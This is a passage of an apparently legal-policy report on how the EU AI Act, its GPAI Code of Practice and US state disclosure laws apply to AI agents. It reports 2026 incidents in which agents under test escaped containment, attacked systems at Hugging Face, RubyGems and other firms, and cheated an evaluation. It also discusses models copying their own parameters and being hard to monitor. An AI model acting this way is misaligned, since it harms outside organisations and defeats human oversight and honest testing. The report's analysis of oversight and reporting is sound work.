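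The developer compares the results with risk tiers it has defined by measurable capabilities. It may release Heron only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The developer has considerable discretion, because it both writes the tiers and decides whether its model has reached them. The AI Office can question those decisions, but the Code sets no numerical limit for loss of control.

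If the tests show that Heron sometimes restarts cancelled tasks, the developer needs safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them. The developer could monitor the model's outputs, train it to accept cancellation or give access only to vetted customers at first. It must also protect Heron's parameters from theft, unless a more capable model is already free to download. Samwald and colleagues count AI models themselves as possible insider threats, so this protection must also prevent Heron from copying its own parameters to another computer.

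The developer sets all this out in a Model Report, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time of release. In the report, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable, what conditions would make them unacceptable, and how it assumes others will build Heron into AI systems. For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. For an agent, a sample can be the full record of its steps, which would let the AI Office see how Heron reached a result.

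The rules on updating this report are especially useful for agents. If the developer later gave Heron access to a payment service, that would not count towards the computing threshold. But under Measure 7.6, access to additional tools can be a reason to update the report, as can more computing at run time or a new way of building the model into products. If the new tool materially undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable, the developer must complete a full new assessment before offering the tool to customers. The rules for high-risk systems are less explicit, because the definition of a substantial modification does not mention tools.

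Even without such a change, the developer must normally update the report every six months while Heron is among its most capable models, unless Heron's capabilities, behaviour and affordances have stayed the same. The developer also monitors Heron in use, including in its own products, and reports serious incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

OpenAI, a signatory to the Code, published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 that covers the same four risks, as well as model reporting, security and incident response (OpenAI, 2026). The company wrote it for both the Code and California's frontier-model law, but still bases its internal decisions on its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, says the two frameworks help the company turn principles into practical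 decisions. This is the company's own description, so it is not evidence of how well OpenAI tests its agents.

### How the Code stays current

Some of the Code's requirements can become stricter without any change to the text. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. A test of Heron's command-line skills that was good enough in July 2025 may therefore be inadequate now. However, each company makes the first judgement about what the state of the art is. Signatories must also reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after a release, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework no longer works.

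Article 56(8) requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a review of the Code "as appropriate". The European Commission has promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by July 2027. The AI Office may propose a faster procedure and may issue guidance between reviews. It will invite signatories to sign any new version, so it cannot impose stricter provisions about agents simply by rewriting the Code.

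The chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter wanted a firmer arrangement and, in a statement on the day of publication, asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code. The mechanism would include regular reviews and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. They also recommended a technical foresight unit because, in their experience, it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to study new developments and work out how they affected the office.

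The Commission does not appear to have begun revising the Code by 5 December 2026. It had not announced a revision, and in September its website still offered the July 2025 version. It has instead used meetings and reports to explain the existing text. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, in which the companies discuss how to apply the Code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the July meeting covered monitoring models after release, copyright, and clauses that let a company take more risk because a competitor has done so. That account does not mention agents, although monitoring after release is relevant to them.

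The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, is the most detailed interpretation of the code so far. It examines Commitment 8, which requires signatories to decide who in their company is responsible for systemic risk. The report interprets the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to set out priorities and a checklist. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which requires a company to assign four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the process works.

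This could help with agents indirectly. One way to comply with Measure 8.1 is to have an executive who monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development. At Heron's developer, that person could object to the payment service without being responsible for a sales target. But the report does not address what a safe agent requires. It shows that the Commission can publish a detailed interpretation of one commitment without reopening the Code, and the Commission could do the same for Appendix 3.2 or Measure 5.1.

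Other EU work on agents has not yet led to changes in the Code. The AI Office joined an exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that, according to the European Commission, tested how to evaluate agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November 2026 and discussed AI companions or agents as possible subjects for its future advice. The forum could eventually influence a revision of the Code, but it was still choosing its topics.

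### Whether late drafting and expert authors made the difference

The Code arguably adapted to agents better than any other part of the EU's AI rules. Its drafters started in autumn 2024, around when Anthropic released its computer-use tool, and finished six months after OpenAI released Operator. The duties the Code explains began to apply about ten months after Anthropic's release, but 32 months after ChatGPT's launch.

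Late drafting cannot be the whole explanation, because EU legislators wrote the Digital Omnibus a year after the Code and mentioned agents only in a list of codes for assessors. What the Code's drafters knew probably mattered, and so did the kind of document they were writing. They could add tool access to a list of risk sources without asking Parliament and the Council to agree on a legal definition of an agent.

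The good timing was also partly luck. The Commission needed a code for August 2025 regardless, and agents happened to become popular while the experts were still writing it. The Code's success in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that its review process can respond to the next change.

The experts who drafted the Code also left parts of it unspecified. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter acknowledged that they had made difficult trade-offs and worked under legal constraints. The law firm Paul, Weiss found that the final version had less detail than earlier drafts on what a risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the limits on agents. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, is more optimistic and describes the Code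 as a powerful incentive for measurably safer practices. General principles have an advantage for agents because they can cover tools that nobody had invented in 2025, but they give the AI Office fewer specific requirements to cite when a company's tests are poor.

The Code is voluntary, which is a common objection to it, and Meta has not signed. Still, companies that refuse to sign cannot ignore it. The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office's first information requests showed that it expected companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. In practice, the Code is becoming the standard of comparison for everyone with duties under Article 55, though a non-signatory can still argue in court that another approach satisfies the Act.

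The Code's limited reach is a more serious weakness. If an independent software firm builds an office assistant on Heron, the Code does not apply to that firm, even though the firm chooses the assistant's tools and decides when it needs approval. Heron's developer must consider such uses if they are foreseeable, and it can restrict the firm's access if it discovers a danger. The developer has much less control if it publishes the model's parameters, because the firm can then run Heron on its own computers and remove the safeguards. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that the Act's rules on misuse are unbalanced as a result, because model providers must address the risk that criminals will use agents for cyberattacks, while agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties.

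The Code also leaves unclear how much a model's developer must foresee. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to explain which integrations into agents count as foreseeable, and what counts as adequate protection against loss of control for an agent. Appendix 3.2 partly answers the first question with its rule on planned products and known uses of similar models, but it does not specify how many combinations of tools the developer must test. The Code gives a procedure for the second question but does not describe an adequate result.

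The Code is least helpful on agents that interact. Suppose thousands of companies use Heron to buy supplies, and their agents all react to a rumoured shortage by ordering more. Each order is sensible alone, but together they could cause the shortage. Heron's developer has to consider such interactions if they could become a systemic risk. To count as one, a risk must have a significant effect on the EU market and be linked to the model's most advanced capabilities. Measure 5.1 lists identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring as possible safeguards, but doesn't say when a developer needs them or how they should work. Gardhouse and Oueslati add that the Code leaves open whether model providers are responsible for such risks at all. The AI Office could settle that in guidance, without waiting for the Code to be revised or signed again.

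The Commission has so far enforced the rules mainly by asking questions. After the formal requests of August 2026, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents, and it appears not to have found any signatory in breach. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other civil-society groups urge EU leaders to follow up with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers report, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. In Heron's case, the AI Office would need to repeat some of the tests to know whether the developer had attached the tools that its customers use.

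## The 2026 incidents in which agents under test reached outside systems

In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing reached the systems of outside organisations. The AI Office responded with its first enforcement steps over agents' conduct. Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a company places a product on the market, but a model with tools can do damage before then. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act applied to these incidents.

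### The incidents

The earliest known case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent security researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. Euractiv also mentions that OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

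In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the break-in the same month. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that an "internal-only research model" had played the largest confirmed part.

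OpenAI may have had an earlier warning. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary by Zhang Ying, reports that safety experts who investigated the incident found that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let the training continue.

Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing that summer and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September. According to Soares, the company said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test because it believed they were within the scope of the exercise.

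Most of this information comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders uncovered the RubyGems case, and the two accounts of it conflict. Other incidents may well have gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

### The case that the Act does not cover models under test

The duties in Chapter V of the Act fall on providers of general-purpose models. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market, whether or not customers pay for it. The definition of a general-purpose model in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market.

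Zhang's commentary concludes from these definitions that Chapter V's duties on documentation, evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity apply only once a model is on the market. On this reading, an unreleased model could be dangerous enough to count as a systemic risk and still fall outside the chapter.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation" and said legal experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a company releases a model.

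The Act's other trigger, "putting into service", does little to extend the Act to agents under test. It applies to AI systems, not models, and covers supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or a company's own use of it in the EU for its intended purpose. It would cover an office assistant that a company builds for its own staff in Paris, but not an experimental agent in an American laboratory.

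The research exemption made more sense for earlier products. A credit-scoring program in a laboratory affects nobody until a bank uses it, so it is reasonable for a product law to apply only from then. But an agent with a command line and a network connection can affect other people during the test.

### The case that the Act does cover them

The European Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main pretraining run until the provider retires the model. If that is correct, OpenAI had to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of its models while it was still training and testing them.

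Some of the Act's wording supports this reading. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. A provider may also have to notify the Commission before training ends if the model will pass the computing threshold. These provisions would achieve little if providers had no duties until release.

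The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also help, because they count a provider's further development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI developed its internal research model from the same pretraining run as a model it was already selling, the guidelines would treat the two as one model. That model would already be on the market, so the exclusion for pre-release research would no longer apply. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if the research model came from a separate pretraining run.

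The lifecycle argument is weakest for a model that its developer never sells. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that passed the computing threshold after extra training, trains a successor from scratch. The successor breaks into another company's network during a test, and the developer then abandons it. The Commission can say that a provider's duties begin with pretraining, but the developer can answer that it never became this model's provider, so the duties never began. To reject that answer, the AI Office would have to treat a plan to release the model as enough to make the developer a provider. Such a plan would be easy to show for most large training runs, because they are too expensive to conduct without some commercial purpose.

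Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house. She considers the question especially important for AI systems that help build their successors, since developers often use such systems only internally.

Recital 97 of the Act lends some support to this view. It says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and the use does not affect people's rights. If both conditions must hold, the exemption may not cover a model that writes much of the code for a company's products, or one that breaks into a platform and exposes its users' data. A recital can guide a court's reading of the Act, but it cannot override the definition in Article 3(63).

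Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. This exception probably does not apply to OpenAI's tests, even though its models reached a real company. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data, and OpenAI did not plan to test its models on Hugging Face.

The Act probably covers the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's flagship model took part. It is much less certain that the Act would cover an incident involving only an experimental model with no connection to anything on sale. No court has ruled on either situation, and the Commission has so far set out its lifecycle reading in guidelines and statements, which do not bind courts.

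### The duty to report serious incidents

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report harm from general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

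Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- A person's death or serious harm to a person's health.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. The definition also refers to an AI system, while Article 55 regulates models. This difference should matter little for agents, because a model connected to tools for a test is very likely also a system.

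The code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from when a signatory learns that its model was involved. It also includes a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. The table applies the categories to the two OpenAI incidents.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report | Hugging Face | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
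| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Unlikely, since the models compromised only part of one platform | No known disruption |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days | Yes | Disputed; OpenAI has not confirmed any attempt to exploit a flaw |
| Death | 10 days | No | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Possible, for example if the models exposed personal data | No known harm |

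The signatory updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. The training company Future Prep wrote that the Act may not have required the report (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). This view has some merit under Article 3(49) alone, because a break-in at a technology company does not obviously match any of the four harms. The case for reporting is much clearer under the Code, since OpenAI has signed it and the models carried out a cyberattack.

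A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Soares says the Act required a report. But the spokesperson's remarks, as Euractiv gives them, establish only that OpenAI did not file one, and Euractiv says the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the law fairly narrowly, because it did not report the German website either.

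By OpenAI's account, its agents did nothing harmful, so it owed no report on RubyGems. Even by the researchers' account, it may not have owed one, because Article 3(49) requires an incident to lead to harm. An agent that tries to exploit a flaw and fails has not caused a serious incident unless the attempt itself did damage. The Code's wording about cyberattacks could cover a failed attempt, but a company could argue that a failed attack is not a serious breach.

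It is also unclear when a five-day deadline would have started. Euractiv calls the RubyGems incident recently discovered. If OpenAI first learned of the incident from the researchers in September, the deadline would have started then. But if staff recognised in May that their agents were using the registry improperly, any deadline would have passed long before September. The unusual communications Zhang mentions also date from May, but she does not connect them to RubyGems.

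Reporting is less useful because the duty does not fully cover failed attempts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the parallel duty for high-risk systems, describes reporting as an early warning system that helps authorities spot dangerous patterns. The RubyGems incident came about two months before the Hugging Face incident. An early report could have led the AI Office to ask how OpenAI contained its agents, although the Office could not have compelled an answer until August.

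The OECD's incident monitor (*EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments*, 2026) has a separate category for "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Act has no such category for model providers to report.

### Why the next incident may not be reportable

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, October 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The facts of the case help explain why reporting could depend on luck. A flagship model took part, so OpenAI could not easily dismiss the incident as a matter of unreleased research. The attack also succeeded, so there was a victim and some damage to describe.

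A small change in either fact could remove the duty. If Heron's unreleased successor carried out the same attack alone, its developer could argue that the incident involved no general-purpose model in the legal sense. If Heron itself attacked a platform whose defences held, the developer could argue that the incident caused none of the listed harms. Yet either event would give the AI Office important evidence of how well the developer controls its agents.

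A developer may report such events anyway, as OpenAI perhaps did with Hugging Face. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster incident reporting. It also disclosed further cases in which its models had behaved unexpectedly. But voluntary reporting leaves the decision with the company that has the most to lose from disclosure. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) write of the summer's incidents in general that companies now decide how, when and what to report.

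The Commission could narrow the gap without amending the Act. It could issue guidance that treats an attempted break-in by an agent as a serious incident when it exposes a failure of containment, and it could ask signatories to report near misses under a revised Code. The guidance would be open to challenge because Article 3(49) clearly defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. Only Parliament and the Council could change that definition. They agreed on the text of the Digital Omnibus before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so they could not have used that amendment to respond to it.

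### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face disclosure. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, had told members of the European Parliament that the Commission might restrict a model's availability in extreme cases, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 101 also allows fines for refusing to answer a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

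Some of these powers do not suit incidents during testing. Withdrawing a model from sale achieves nothing if the developer was not selling it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model involved and is using another. He thinks regulators should clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Such a limit, if the Commission could order it, would address the cause of the incidents more directly than a recall.

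The two OpenAI incidents also happened before the Commission could enforce the duties for new models, which had applied since August 2025. OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct that predates the power to fine. But if OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident, its failure to do so continued after 2 August, when enforcement began.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a broader count of staff who work on AI safety, made before the powers took effect. The Office also has outside help. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June. According to Mätzler, the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model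 testing. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful for incidents inside a laboratory, which outsiders may never see.

Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission has the legal powers it needs but must give the AI Office the political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately. By early October the Commission also faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Office's evaluation unit has roughly one person for each of the more than 30 providers that received its first requests for information.

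### What the Commission has done

The AI Office sent those requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether providers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The Office therefore asked about containment across the industry before it sent questions specifically about the summer's incidents.

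On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information about those incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of a Euronews report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

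The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. If developers cannot reliably monitor their agents, they may not know how many incidents they have had, and a duty to report them will not produce a complete record.

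Effects in the EU also matter legally because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level". The Commission's case would be stronger if an agent had reached an organisation in Europe. Hugging Face has users around the world, but the Commission would still need to show how the attack affected the EU.

### What the Commission has said

The Commission's public statements have gone further than its actions. In August, Virkkunen and other officials warned that some models had escaped their test environments. In early September the Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously, and later that month it gave Soares its lifecycle reading. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen promised that the Commission would take all necessary steps to make companies follow the rules. She has also said incidents like the one at Hugging Face are likely to recur and often cross borders.

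These statements show that the Commission believes the Act covers models under test. They do not commit the Commission to a finding against any company, and it has not yet defended its lifecycle-based reading of the Act in an enforcement decision.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's claim that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation, a finding of breach or a fine over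 any of the incidents. By then, about seven months had passed since OpenAI's agents reached RubyGems, and about four since the Commission's enforcement powers began.

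## EU and state rules on telling people they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or with certain content that one has generated. It has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers systems whether or not they are high-risk, so a vendor cannot escape it by excluding high-risk uses from its product. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the article's four duties:

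- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable.
- Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or to systems that categorise them by biometric data.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

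The notice and marking duties matter most for agents, and both fall on the provider.

### When an agent must identify itself

The EU AI Act's notice duty applies to an AI system if its provider intends it to interact directly with people. Interaction means a two-way exchange of information or actions, which either side can start. The European Commission considers that an agent meets this test if it can interact with the person instructing it, or with anyone else while it carries out a task. The Commission's examples include agents that make bookings, manage correspondence and negotiate contracts.

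A provider often cannot predict whom its agent will contact. In that case, the Commission expects the provider to build and instruct the agent to identify itself as AI whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including one who represents a company.

The Commission also wants an agent to name the person it is acting for, so that people know who delegated the task and who is accountable for it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) made a similar proposal a month earlier, but for the platforms that agents visit. Naming the user is useful because a restaurant can hold a customer, but not software, to a booking. However, Article 50(1) only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has invented an extra duty.

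Each new person must receive the notice by the start of the interaction. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, including those where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and keep control over them. An agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, and it must disclose that it is AI when asked. A sentence in the terms of service or a vague word like "assistant" is not enough.

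Providers do not have to tell people they are dealing with AI if it is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but it would not cover an agent that phones members of the public in a natural-sounding voice.

The notice duty exists to help people decide how far to trust what they hear or read. The Commission therefore excludes "backend machine-to-machine calls" between AI systems, including agents, if the outputs are not meant for a person.

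### Marking what an agent produces

The marking duty covers an agent's output if it is AI-generated text, images, audio or video that people can perceive. The provider does not have to mark the agent's reasoning, web requests or browser clicks. Source code and messages that only machines process are also exempt. The Digital Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for generative systems already on the market.

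In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which explains how to mark and label content. It calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, although Meta had not signed the code for general-purpose models. The transparency code does not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, so an agent's provider has to choose its own way of telling them.

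### Three cases under the AI Act

Suppose the accountancy practice's office assistant can now make phone calls, and the manager asks it to book a restaurant table for a client dinner. The employee who answers is a natural person, even though they are working for a business, so the software firm that sells the assistant must design it to announce at the start of the call that it is an AI system calling for the practice. A distinctive tone alone would not be enough. If the employee hands the call to a colleague, the assistant must repeat the notice.

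Article 50(1) does not require the practice to tell the restaurant's employee that they are dealing with AI, because that duty falls on the AI system's provider. The same is true of a private person who uses an assistant to book a birthday dinner. If the restaurant takes bookings through an automated web form, the assistant can fill it in without disclosing that it is AI.

The assistant's voice is also AI-generated audio, which the software firm would normally have to mark. The European Commission allows an exemption for content that people consume immediately and nobody records, if marking is not technically feasible and the listeners know it is AI-generated. An unrecorded phone call may qualify.

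In the second case, the manager asks the assistant to email a stranger who owns an office the practice might rent. Nannini and colleagues pointed out in April 2026 that the recipient of such an email may not know that AI is involved. The Commission's guidelines give an AI label at the top of an agent's email as an example of suitable notice. The software firm must give the owner that notice and also mark the text in a machine-readable way.

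The firm owes no notice if the assistant only drafts the email and the manager properly reviews and sends it, because the manager is then the one corresponding with the owner. Having the chance to review the email is not enough. If the manager approves the email without reading it, the notice duty probably still applies.

A label is also of little use if a fraudster can fake it. Nannini and colleagues warn that nobody can meet the transparency duty if attackers can impersonate an agent, because the recipient cannot tell which system is writing. The Commission suggests electronic credentials, such as those in the EU's digital identity wallets, but asks for verifiable identification only "to the extent feasible".

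In the third case, the assistant negotiates a software subscription with a supplier's AI sales agent, and a sales manager at the supplier reads the messages the next morning. While the agents are exchanging messages, there is no person to notify. The manager's later reading makes the case less clear, because the Commission's exclusion does not cover outputs meant for a person. If the supplier requires a manager to approve every deal, the assistant's messages are arguably meant for that manager.

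But the notice duty also applies only to direct interaction, and somebody who reads a transcript does not exchange anything with the assistant. The software firm therefore probably does not have to notify the sales manager unless the manager joins the conversation. A cautious firm could avoid the question by having the assistant identify itself in its first message to anyone, since it is often unclear whether a person or a program will reply.

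The provider of the supplier's own agent has a duty to the manager: the agent should identify itself as AI when it reports back, including when it has relied on another AI system's output. But under the Commission's wording, the agent does not have to reveal that the practice was also using an agent. The marking duty may help more, because the exemption for messages between agents ends once a person sees them. The manager could then run the assistant's messages through a detection tool, but would probably do so only if they already suspected AI.

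### Utah's disclosure law

Utah has made its disclosure law less suitable for agents. The 2024 version, *Generative artificial intelligence* in the Utah Code, defined generative AI partly as a system that "interacts with a person". *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, changed this to a system designed "to simulate human conversation with a consumer". The legislature amended the chapter again in 2026 but kept that wording.

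The current law, Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies mainly to suppliers, meaning businesses that regularly sell to consumers or otherwise take part in consumer transactions. A supplier has to disclose its use of AI in such a transaction only if the individual clearly asks. Licensed professionals, however, must disclose AI without being asked when, for example, it gives a client personal financial advice. The state cannot penalise a business for breaking these disclosure rules if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the interaction and throughout it. Otherwise, the penalty can be up to $2,500 per violation.

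This law protects customers from sellers, but in the restaurant case the assistant acts for a customer. So the practice has no duty to disclose the AI, even if the restaurant's employee asks. If the restaurant used an agent to phone a private diner about a booking, the restaurant would have to disclose the AI when the diner asked.

For the same reason, the law does not apply to the email to the office owner. If the practice used the assistant to offer tax services to private individuals, it would have to disclose the AI to any who asked. The negotiation is not covered, because it is between two businesses.

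Another Utah provision suits agents better. A company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection law cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI "undertook the violative act", so a business that lets an agent deal with consumers remains responsible for what the agent does as well as what it writes.

### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them regardless, and remind them at least every three hours during continuing conversations. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or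 $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The office assistant is probably not a companion chatbot, because SB 243 excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or a business's operations. The law would then cover none of the three cases.

A personal assistant that remembers its user and chats about their day is more likely to qualify, even if its vendor sells it for practical tasks. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it qualifies unless an exemption applies. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the bill might cover virtual assistants.

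If such an assistant phoned the restaurant, the employee could argue that the notice duty covers them because it refers to a "reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot", which is broader than the chatbot's user. The operator could reply that the law is about platforms where users engage with chatbots. The wording of the notice duty supports the employee's reading, but the rest of the law supports the operator's.

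| Case | AI Act | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office assistant phones a restaurant | The assistant's vendor owes notice to whoever answers | No duty | No duty; arguable for a personal companion |
| It emails a stranger | The vendor owes notice to the recipient, unless a person properly reviews and sends the email | No duty, unless it writes for a seller and a consumer asks | No duty; arguable for a personal companion |
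| It negotiates with a supplier's agent, and a manager later reads the messages | The vendor probably owes the manager no notice; the supplier's own agent should identify itself to the manager | No duty | No duty |

### Why guidance was enough to cover agents

The Commission could apply the notice duty to agents without an amendment because the duty depends on contact with a person, not on how much computing went into the model. A restaurant employee needs to know they are dealing with AI whether it is a chatbot or an agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says an agent that corresponds or negotiates for its user is covered by interpretation. The two state laws also depend on interaction, but they add conditions about the person's role or the chatbot's social abilities that most contacts between an agent and a third party do not meet.

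Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, a commentary on the draft guidelines, calls the rule for agents whose contacts cannot be predicted a "notable expansion" because the Act does not mention agents. That description seems too strong, because an agent that phones a restaurant clearly interacts with the person who answers. The requirement that the agent name its user is a better example of an expansion.

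Article 50(1) covers systems "intended" to interact with people, so a vendor could claim that it never meant its agent to contact anyone. The Commission's test of whether contact is reasonably likely would defeat most such claims. But a court might give more weight to the vendor's intent, as it might under the high-risk rules.

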